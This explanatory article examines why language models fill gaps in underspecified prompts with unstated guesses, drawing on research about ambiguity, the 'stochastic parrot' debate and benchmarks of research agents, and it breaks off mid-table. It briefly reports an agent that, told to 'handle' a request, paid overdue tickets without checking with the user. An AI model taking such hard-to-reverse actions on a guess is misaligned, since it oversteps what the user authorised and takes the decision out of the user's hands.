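# Why language models misread what users want and fill gaps in prompts with false assumptions

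## What a language model does with an incomplete request

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in reply to text. The text a user types is the prompt, and the result the user wants is the intent. Prompts rarely include the whole intent. Someone who types only "plan a birthday dinner" also has in mind a number of guests, a budget and perhaps a guest who doesn't eat fish. The model usually writes a full menu anyway, based on guesses that it leaves out of the reply.

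### How a model produces a reply

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "she put the kettle", the token "on" gets a high probability and "purple" a tiny one. The software around the model picks a token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a marker comes up that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

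P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and these add up to one whatever the prompt contains. An online booking form will not submit with an empty date field, but a language model has no required fields, so a prompt with half the facts missing still has likely and unlikely continuations. A question back to the user is one of these continuations, and it shares the probability with every possible opening of an answer. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so once a reply includes "Rochester, New York", the rest of the answer will probably concern New York even if the user never named a state.

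Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is given the opening of a document and learns to predict what comes next, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Training repeats this over an enormous collection of text, each time slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because the collection also includes quizzes and exam papers.

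Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers format the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's part. They train it on examples of good replies and then, commonly, on people's preferences. Raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score well. Anthropic describes the outcome as a character that the model simulates. The model still generates text token by token, so whether that character guesses or asks depends on which response the two stages of training have made more probable.

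### What a prompt can leave out

An underspecified prompt leaves out information that a reader would need to determine what the user wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *What Prompts Don't Say* that when this happens, "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible." Their example is a travel chatbot whose developer sets its tone and rules out bookings but doesn't specify whether it should mention entry visas. The chatbot can follow these instructions with or without mentioning visas, but a traveller who isn't told about them could be turned back at the border.

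The word "inconsistent" matters in that definition because a request, such as one for a single reason to exercise, can have many good answers that don't conflict with each other. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), which presents a test set of search queries and instructions, counts such open questions as unambiguous for that reason.

A prompt is ambiguous when its wording allows two or more distinct readings, which is one way of being underspecified. A prompt with a single reading can also be underspecified. "Help me write a Valentine's card to my husband," for example, gives the writer no information about the husband. Many researchers use "ambiguous" for both kinds of prompt. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a relation between a request and its context,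 which would allow a gap to close without any change in the wording. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. That could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, until the chatbot's stored notes show that the user follows San Francisco.

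The gaps in factual questions tend to fall into a few recurring kinds. Su and Cardie (2026) distinguish six in *Knowing but Not Showing*, plus a seventh category for other cases, such as unfinished sentences.

| Kind of gap | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
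| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 film |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The American or the British broadcast |

Identity and version are easy to mix up. The Ben Stones are different people who share a name, while the three Annies are versions of one work. A short question can also have several gaps, as in "Who was the president?", which lacks both a country and a year.

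### How common the gaps are

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google search. Paid annotators searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they reworded the question as little as possible to make a separate version for each answer. Over half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two plausible answers. The share in the training set was 47%, probably because only one annotator worked on each question there and missed some answers.

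Many of these gaps do not show in the wording. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out looks complete, but Wikipedia gives 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* calls such gaps knowledge-dependent and distinguishes them from those a reader can spot in the prompt itself. To find a knowledge-dependent gap, a reader has to know something about the subject, and users often ask because they lack that knowledge.

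The "over half" figure is good evidence that gaps are common, but weak evidence about how often they do harm. The annotators were looking for second answers, and few people who ask for a film's release date have the premiere in mind. Some of the extra answers also come from the method. For "When does the new family guy season come out?" the annotators listed up to three recent seasons so that the answer wouldn't depend on when the question was asked, though whoever typed it surely meant the next one. The figure also covers only factual questions, not requests for a card, an itinerary or a piece of code.

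### Inferable and private details

Whether a gap does harm depends largely on whether a reader could have filled it. An inferable detail is an unstated fact that any competent reader can work out from common knowledge. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash presumably wants to wash a car, so they need to take it with them. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, gives many such examples and says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants "a word that means happy" may want several options, and one who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its argument changed. A programmer who shares code in one language expects it back in the same language and is unlikely to think of saying so.

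A private detail is one that only the user knows, such as the budget for the dinner, the husband's name, or the honeymoon joke that belongs in the card. Even a reader who understands every word of the prompt has to guess such a detail or ask for it.

If a model misses a detail that a person would have inferred, such as that a Valentine's card should be affectionate, that is evidence that it understood the request poorly. A wrong guess at a private detail, such as what the couple did last summer, shows only that the model guessed. Complaints about chatbots often fail to distinguish these failures, partly because most prompts leave out both kinds of detail.

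According to Yang and colleagues, developers write short prompts expecting the model to fill in the rest with common sense, as a person would. This is reasonable for details that can be inferred, and models sometimes do fill them in. In 41.1% of cases in their experiments on three models, the model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. The models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and much worse on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather.

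There is no sharp line between details a model can infer and details only the user knows. A user who asks about colleges in Rochester probably means the one in New York, the largest city with that name, but a model that assumes this is still guessing.

### Three possible replies

The *Model Spec* includes the example "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?", to which a model can respond in three ways. It can list the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology without mentioning that it guessed the location, which is a silent assumption. It can give the same list but say that the colleges are in Rochester, New York, and that the user may have meant a different Rochester, which is a stated assumption. Or it can ask a clarifying question, whether the user means New York or Minnesota, before listing any colleges.

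Here, OpenAI wants the model to state its assumption and treats only asking a question as a violation. For the Valentine's card, however, the violation is writing a generic card full of stock phrases, and the model should first ask about the tone and the couple's memories. A model can also deliver a draft and ask about the gaps in the same reply.

Silent assumptions can be very small. In another OpenAI example, a user wants to know what to ask a nurse before a procedure, and the faulty reply begins "You should ask her", which assumes the nurse is a woman. Not every silent assumption is a fault. Any reply makes dozens of them, such as which language to use and roughly how long to be, and nobody wants a list. They cause trouble when they are wrong and the user cannot see them. A reader in Minnesota who gets the college list with its assumption stated notices the mistake at once. By contrast,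 one question in the data of Min and colleagues is about the season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, and a user who is told only "season 7" cannot tell that there was another possible answer.

An agent, a model that can operate other software, may act on its guess before the user reads anything. She and her colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request without explaining how. The agent pays some overdue tickets, which is hard to reverse, when it could also have rejected the request or shown it to the user.

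### Other errors that look similar

A model can give a wrong answer because it misjudged what the user meant or because it has a fact wrong. Min and colleagues include a question about how many sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) the American football player Clay Matthews made in his career. Clay Matthews Jr. made 69.5 and his son, Clay Matthews III, made 91.5. If the user meant the father, a model that replies 91.5 has misjudged the intent, while one that replies 40 has the fact wrong, since neither man made 40. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about the answer, which they call epistemic uncertainty, from uncertainty about what the question denotes. A web search can resolve the first by showing how many sacks each man made, but it can't show which man the user meant.

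A prompt can contain a false assumption without missing any information. When a user opens with "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the false assumption is the user's own, and OpenAI wants the model to correct it gently and carry on the conversation. A model can also misread a complete request. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead.

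### Four explanations and three questions

Explanations differ for why models so often make an assumption without saying so. One is that a system trained to predict text has no grasp of communicative intent, meaning what a speaker wants to bring about by speaking, and so cannot tell that anything is missing. Another is that the model does infer an intent, but it is the average user's, so the model serves people with unusual wishes badly. A third blames post-training, in which raters may prefer a finished answer to a clarifying question. A fourth holds that there is little to explain, because questions take up the user's time, most guesses turn out well, and a good human assistant would guess too. These views disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether models notice the gap. If post-training is to blame, a model should be able to point out a gap when asked about it, yet answer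 without mentioning it in ordinary use, a pattern that Su and Cardie looked for. The second is whether models supply the details that any person would infer. A predictor without understanding should do this poorly, while one that has learned what the average user wants should do it well. The third is whether models recover when the missing details arrive, since guessing first is sensible only if the user can still correct a bad guess afterwards.

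## The view that text predictors do not understand what people mean

Many people think a chatbot misreads requests because it predicts text, and a text predictor has no idea what anyone means. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, developed this view into a careful argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, still describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

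### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller begin with definitions, which Bender also gives in a set of lecture slides, the University of Washington's *Neural language models*. Form is the physical side of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the meaning relation M is a set of pairs:

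M ⊆ E × I

Each pair joins an expression to something a speaker might want to bring about by using it. One expression can appear in many pairs. "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window or a complaint about the landlord. On this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from the expression and its context. Listeners therefore always have to infer more than the words state, and an underspecified prompt only leaves them more to infer.

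In the thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent, but it has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no human language, so it can learn only which signals tend to follow which. In time it predicts B's replies very well. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself.

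The octopus can manage small talk by producing remarks like B's old comparisons of sunsets to lava lamps. When A announces a new coconut catapult and explains how to build one, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it satisfies A with "Cool idea! Great job!", which suits most happy announcements. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. Useful advice depends on knowing what bears and sticks are, and the octopus has never had contact with either. To show what it might send, Bender and Koller took replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!"

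Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus failed because it had never learned meaning, and that no amount of eavesdropping could have taught it. They argue that a learner needs access to the world outside the text, where it can guess what speakers want and test the guess. Some exchanges went well, they explain, because A, an active listener, made sense of the octopus's messages and credited the octopus with the meaning. A user who receives a pleasant menu from a chatbot may do the same.

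The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made an earlier version of the argument. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller add a version about software, in which a model trains on the text of all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, but never on what the programs do when they run. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the result. They admit that this request is unfair, and their point is that it is unfair because the text of the code leaves out what the computer is supposed to do with it.

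### Stochastic parrots

A year later Bender returned to the subject with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two others in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which starts from how people talk. Speakers share common ground, know that they share it, and keep track of each other's states of mind. Even when reading a stranger's text, people build a partial picture of the writer and use it to interpret the words. According to the paper, a language model has no communicative intent and lacks "any model of the reader's state of mind", because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper calls it a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how they usually combine; "stochastic" means random in line with a set of probabilities.

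For incomplete requests, that remark about the reader's state of mind matters most. A friend who hears "plan a birthday dinner" thinks about the person asking. If a model can't do anything comparable, it has no basis for choosing among the dinners that would fit the request.

Bender hasn't softened this position. In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender describes how these models work as "form only" and objects even to calling their errors "hallucinations", since the word suggests that a model is trying to be right and sometimes fails. On Bender's account, the model only predicts a likely next word, and if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still classes language models as machines that generate synthetic media.

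The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a fuller version of this argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that what a word means on a given occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends, and that models have no suitable intentions. Their examples resemble underspecified prompts. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall if Sita is comparing him with other boys his age.

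### The version in prompting advice

Most users see a much shorter version of the argument, such as the line "GPTs can't read your mind" in OpenAI's 2023 guide to writing prompts (GPT is the name of its model series). The guide advised users to include whatever the model would otherwise have to guess, and it paired weak prompts with better ones. For example, it changed "Who's president?" to a question about Mexico's president in 2021, and "How do I add numbers in Excel?" to a request to add up rows of dollar amounts across a whole sheet and put the sums in a column called "Total".

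This is sound advice, but poor evidence that models don't understand. Nearly all the details in the better prompts are private, so even a human expert on Excel couldn't have known about the "Total" column. The guide also warns users that a vague prompt leaves the model to guess what they mean, which Bender thinks a model can't do.

### The argument in four steps

None of these authors set out to explain why chatbots fill gaps badly. Applied to that question, their reasoning comes to this:

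1. A language model learns only from the form of text.
2. Form alone does not reveal communicative intent.
3. To fill a gap in a request correctly, a reader has to know the intent behind it.
4. So the model fills the gap with whatever is statistically likely.

The steps about form come from Bender and Koller, and the step about filling gaps applies Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about ambiguous words. Each step is less plausible than it seems at first reading.

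### What a model learns from

GPT-2 had only pretraining, so it was fair to describe it as a system that had learned from form alone. Chatbots now also go through post-training, which draws on people's preferences, and a preference is a fact about how a person reacted. The octopus in the thought experiment could not have learned such facts by eavesdropping on the cable, and it never found out whether A liked its advice.

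Bender and Koller cite evidence that exposure to language through television or radio is not enough for children to learn it, and that children learn words faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing. The octopus in their thought experiment had no chance to test its guesses about what speakers want. Post-training gives a model a limited chance to do this. The model produces a reply, and a signal shaped by people's judgments makes similar replies more or less likely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that fine-tuning, their term for this later training, works much like pretraining, so a model that answers questions is still predicting which tokens will follow. Their account describes training on example answers well enough, but it fits training on preferences less well because the target there is a reply that people rate highly, whether or not anyone has written it.

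Still, the raters are not the user. A model can learn from their judgments that people asking for a birthday dinner tend to like being asked about allergies, but not what a particular guest is allergic to.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen also object to the premise, in an argument that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to a teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Lucy knows nothing else about him, but she has picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words can refer to things just as Lucy's do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name takes an intention to borrow it, and they quote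 the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark.

The dispute about Peano matters little for incomplete requests. Even if a chatbot's word "Rochester" refers, in the fullest philosophical sense, to the city in New York, the chatbot still gives the wrong list of colleges if the user lives in Minnesota.

### Reading intent off text

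The claim that form does not reveal intent carries most of the argument, and it has attracted the most direct reply. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people wrote the training text, and that they wrote it because they believed and wanted things. Someone with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, and the intention produces an utterance U. Summing over everything the writer might have had in mind gives the probability of the text:

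P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I)

Although the model is given only text, the opening of a document is evidence about the writer's beliefs and aims, which affect how the document continues. A model that infers them will predict the next words better than one that doesn't, so training on prediction encourages this inference.

Andreas tested the idea in a toy world where an imaginary encyclopedia had three groups of authors. One group believed a certain set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Although some documents contradicted others, the model learned to write like one author at a time, and its output contained the three types in nearly equal shares. A simple statistical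 test could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of a document. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one group, 89% of what the model wrote fitted that group's beliefs.

Andreas describes a similar effect in real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit inside the model came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was good or bad. When the researchers fixed the unit at one extreme or the other, the model wrote positive or negative reviews. The model had learned from the form of the text alone to represent and use something the writers wanted to convey.

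These results refute the strict version of the premise, that text can teach a model nothing about intent, but they don't show that models learn enough about it. Whether a reviewer is pleased is a crude fact about a writer, and the toy world has only three kinds of mind. Andreas also reports failures. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death but then recalled her always making it for them, which no author with coherent beliefs would write. Andreas claims only that the model can simulate a writer with beliefs and aims, not that it has its own.

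The octopus example also shows that inferring intent is only part of the problem. The octopus could surely work out that B was encouraging, and could even work out that A wanted help, but it failed because it knew nothing about bears.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) address that half of the problem in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that Bender and Koller assume, but never show, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and a "perpetual motion machine" can't exist, yet people understand both terms. Even "postage stamp" is only loosely tied to the familiar bit of gummed paper. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. Something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. In this view, which philosophers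 call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in such relations to other concepts.

Relations among concepts also let a reader infer details that a writer leaves out. A person who asks how to post a letter may not mention a stamp, but anyone who has the concept of posting knows that one is needed. These relations leave traces in text. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon, since gravity produced the moon's movements just as human concepts produced the text. Among other evidence, they cite a model that learned only from text and recovered much of how colours relate to each other. They concede that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile, but they argue that this is because its concept of a coconut is incomplete, not because it has no concept at all.

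They are more cautious about people's wishes. Among the things that models still lacked in 2022, they list knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words, which a model needs to interpret an incomplete request. They consider it "probable" that large models do some implicit planning when they produce sentences, but this is a conjecture. They claim more firmly that a model's training data can't show what it has or hasn't learned, so experiments are needed to find out whether it understands. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the history of philosophy to reach a compatible conclusion: if meaning is reference, models trained on text lack it, but they may well have what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, the way an expression presents its object.

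### Filling a gap correctly

The main fault of the next step is that it treats all gaps alike. Filling in an inferable detail takes general knowledge and a rough idea of the goal. For example, a reader doesn't need to know anything special about the person who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A private detail does depend on the user's intent, but understanding the request doesn't reveal that intent. Suppose sixty of every hundred people who type a certain request want one thing and forty want another. A reader who understands the request perfectly, but who has only the words and answers at once with a single guess, will still disappoint at least forty of them.

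Hattiangadi and Schoubye show convincingly that the words "a bat is stuck in the window" don't determine what Sita means, but a human reader who received only those words on a slip of paper couldn't tell either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model turns the letters b-a-t into the same string of numbers whether the subject is animals or cricket. This is true only of the first stage of processing. In later stages, the model combines the numbers for each token with those of the tokens around it, so "bat" in a message about a cricket match ends up with a different representation from "bat" in a message about a cave. If the surrounding text is also identical, the representation is too, and only more information or a clarifying question can resolve the ambiguity.

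Their account shifts some of the burden to the user. A speaker, they write, can't intend a meaning that the audience has no way of working out. Sita can't say "boot" to a group of Canadians and mean the trunk of a car. By the same standard, someone who types "plan a birthday dinner" with a fish allergy in mind has not yet said anything about fish, though one may still wish the chatbot had asked about allergies.

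*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a definition of understanding that an experiment can check. A model understands users' intent if it gives the same spread of replies to prompts that express the same intent, however they are worded, and different replies to prompts that express different intents. For example, "What's 1+2?" and "Add one and two" should produce the same spread of replies. Usefully, the definition does not depend on inner experience or on what words ultimately refer to. Its limit is that a model's probabilities depend on the text it receives. Two users who type the same words, with no other context, get replies from the same distribution even if they want different things, and a test of this kind cannot count that as the model's failure.

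### What "statistically likely" covers

How likely a continuation is depends on the text that precedes it, which complicates the argument's contrast between what is likely and what the user meant. In an example from Andreas, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that Pat is wrong. Both continuations are statistically likely because the model has taken account of what Pat would believe. A model that is good enough at predicting text from people's beliefs and wishes can do much of what Bender says requires understanding.

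The predictions vary a great deal in quality. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on records of New York taxi journeys. It gave usable directions in Manhattan. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its internal state, they found flyovers and direct connections that don't exist, and the model proposed impossible routes when requests included closures and diversions. The article quotes the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who thinks that models combine partial pictures of the world with shallower rules of thumb. If so, the sceptics are right about only some requests, and models should do worst on unusual ones.

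In 2026, models began to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which was a different kind of evidence against the claim that they only mimic text. Communications of the ACM reports that an earlier system, Google's AlphaProof, solved Math Olympiad problems by writing proofs in the formal language Lean until a checking program accepted one. No model can copy a proof that nobody has written before, and a long proof rarely comes out right by chance. But such problems state every condition, so a system can be excellent at solving them and still be bad at noticing when a request leaves a condition out. For example, the famous invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians chose each of those words to close a gap. They specify "separable",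 for instance, because the answer for larger spaces is easily shown to be yes.

The four steps also don't explain why the model guesses instead of asking. People who receive vague requests often reply with a question, so a model that only imitated human conversation would ask fairly often. To explain why chatbots rarely do, the sceptic has to add a claim about either the documents in the training data or what post-training rewards.

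### What the view predicts

If a language model has no grasp at all of what users intend, it has nothing to compare a prompt with, so it should fail to notice gaps. It should do badly even when a researcher asks it directly whether a request is missing something, unless the wording reveals the gap, as an "it" or "they" with nothing to refer to might.

If text predictors do not understand what people mean, they should also miss details that a person could infer, especially in situations that few people have written about. Familiar cases are a weak test, because a model may have seen thousands of Valentine's cards and can write an affectionate one without any idea of what affection is for. A better test is an unusual errand where the usual answer is wrong for a reason that any child could see. Success on such cases would favour Piantadosi and Hill's account, and failure would favour the octopus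 argument.

If text predictors do not understand what people mean, changing only the reward should not help much. Rewarding a model that can't tell complete requests from incomplete ones for clarifying questions should make it ask more of them everywhere, including where nothing is missing. If a modest change in the reward instead leads the model to ask only when something is missing, it could probably already tell the requests apart, and its earlier training had given it little reason to use that ability.

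## The view that models guess what the average user would want

A model that is good at inferring what most people mean by a request can still misjudge what a particular user means. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain false assumptions this way in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that a model learns from its training what people usually mean, and relies on this when the conversation doesn't reveal what the particular user means.

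### The intent formula

Liu and colleagues split the production of a reply into two parts, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the context (everything in the conversation so far), R is a reply, and I is an intent that might lie behind the user's words. P(I | C) is the probability of that intent given the conversation, which Liu and colleagues call inference. P(R | I) is the probability that the model gives this reply when it knows the intent, which they call execution. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each possible intent, and Σ adds up the results. It assumes that once the model has the intent, the wording of the conversation makes no further difference to the reply, but it doesn't require the model to go through a list of intents.

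Suppose that 70% of the people who type "plan a birthday dinner" want a meal for adults and the other 30% want one for children. A certain model suggests wine in 80% of its menus for adults and never suggests it for children. If the prompt doesn't reveal who is coming, the formula gives:

P(wine | prompt) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.56

A parent who types those four words gets a menu with wine more than half the time, even though the model never suggests wine when told the guests are children. The model makes no mistakes in execution, and its 70% figure is correct for the population, but that figure gives no information about this particular parent.

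A model's prior is the probability it gives each possible intent before it has any details about the user. Liu and colleagues argue that without those details, a model relies on its prior and chooses the most probable intent. If so, the parent would always get a menu meant for adults.

### Three missing details

Most prompts have several gaps, and the errors add up. Say the dinner prompt leaves out the guests' ages, the budget and the diet, that the commonest value of each is right for 70% of users, and that the three are independent of each other. A model that always picks the commonest value gets all three right for only about a third of users:

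0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

With ten such details, the share falls below 3%, so hardly anyone is average in every respect. Real details are rarely independent, though. For example, a family with small children may also want a cheap meal. With three details, the share could be anywhere from 10%, if each wrong guess affects different people, to 70%, if the wrong guesses always affect the same people.

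The most common value is still the best guess. If each detail had two possible values and the model picked one at random, in proportion to how common each was in the population, it would get any given detail right 58% of the time and all three right only 20% of the time.

A larger model can't improve on that guess, because it also computes the same probabilities for everyone who types the same prompt. More training might teach it that the true share is 72% and not 70%, but its guess would stay the same. Liu and colleagues express the limit as conditional entropy, H(I | C), the uncertainty about the intent that remains once the model has the conversation. Only new information about the user can reduce it. For a single detail that splits users 70 to 30, the entropy is 0.88 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a known fact.

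### Whether scale helps

Liu and colleagues conclude that making models bigger doesn't solve the problem and even makes it worse, because a bigger model fits the average user more closely. The first part follows mathematically for private details, but the conclusion is too strong for gaps in general. Some missing details can be inferred from common knowledge, and more capable models tend to have more of it. Yang and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, reliably met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Prompts also contain faint clues about their writers, and a better model may make more use of them. For example, someone who spells "favourite" with a "u" is more likely to have a budget in pounds than in dollars.

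Liu and colleagues take their evidence from a benchmark in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. They write that stronger models score higher on it, but that every model scores about 60% lower than it does when given the complete instruction. Laban and Hayashi put the average loss at 39%.

The two figures probably come from the same column of results. The numbers in that column are the scores from piecemeal conversations as a percentage of the scores with complete instructions, though Laban and Hayashi describe them as performance drops. Across 15 models they range from 50.5 to 66.1 and average 61, so the models keep about 60% of their performance and lose about 39%. Elsewhere in their paper, Liu and colleagues give the loss as roughly 30%. In their own tests, GPT-4o-mini lost 38%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking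 36% and GPT-5.2 48%.

With the figure corrected, the loss ranges from 34% to nearly 50%, so it is less constant than they suggest. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran newer models on the same kind of test. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss. Some models lose much less than others, but size and general ability evidently don't fully determine how much a model loses.

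The simulated user in the benchmark also reveals every piece of information by the end of each conversation. When Laban and Hayashi put the same pieces into one message, models kept 95% of their original score. If models guess what the average user would want, their guesses should improve as the details arrive, so a loss that remains after the user has given every detail needs another explanation.

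### Research questions with the details removed

A fairer test never supplies the missing details. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, UNDERSPEC-DR, on deep research agents. These agents use a language model to search the web and the scientific literature repeatedly and then write a long report with citations.

Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, asked an agent called DR Tulu real questions for two weeks. When a report disappointed them, they reworded the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information that the first one had lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.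 All 203 first questions had led to disappointing reports, so these figures don't show how often researchers leave out such information in general.

Wen and colleagues then used a model to remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets, and checked the results by hand. They gave both versions of each question to DR Tulu, to another specialised agent called Tongyi-DR, and to GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report's coverage, meaning how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. Removing all of this information reduced average coverage by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms often caused a clear drop too. Removing preferences usually had less effect, perhaps because an agent's usual format suits most people.

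Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, hardly changed. For DR Tulu it was 50.5% with complete questions and 50.9% with the most incomplete ones. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues left out Tongyi-DR because it doesn't cite sources explicitly. The reports were about as well sourced as before but answered a different question, and a reader could not have discovered this by checking the references.

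One question was about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another was about how sodium hydroxide improves zeolite, a mineral that picks up gases, for purifying biogas. When the question mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites anyway, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Those are presumably the usual materials, so the most likely guess was right, while tonsils were a much less likely guess in the first question.

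The agents' searches fit this view. Wen and colleagues tried to trace each word of a search to the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already found, and counted the rest as untraced. With incomplete questions, fewer of the words came from the user, and in most comparisons more were untraced. Wen and colleagues take the untraced words as a sign that the agent drew on what it had learned in training. This is plausible, though part of the shift is automatic, because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. When all the details were removed from the questions, the agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and found more new documents. However, they made no greater use of what they found when they chose the next search.

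The agents never receive the missing details, so the results also bear on the claim about scale. On the ResearchQA test set, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their coverage, although DR Tulu runs on an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.4 is presumably many times larger. That is close to what Liu and colleagues would predict. On ScholarQA-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 lost 26% and Tongyi-DR lost 53%. With only three agents, all trained differently, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from size.

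Wen and colleagues also classified whether the agents asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table shows the percentage in each category for the most incomplete questions.

| Agent | Test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
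| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
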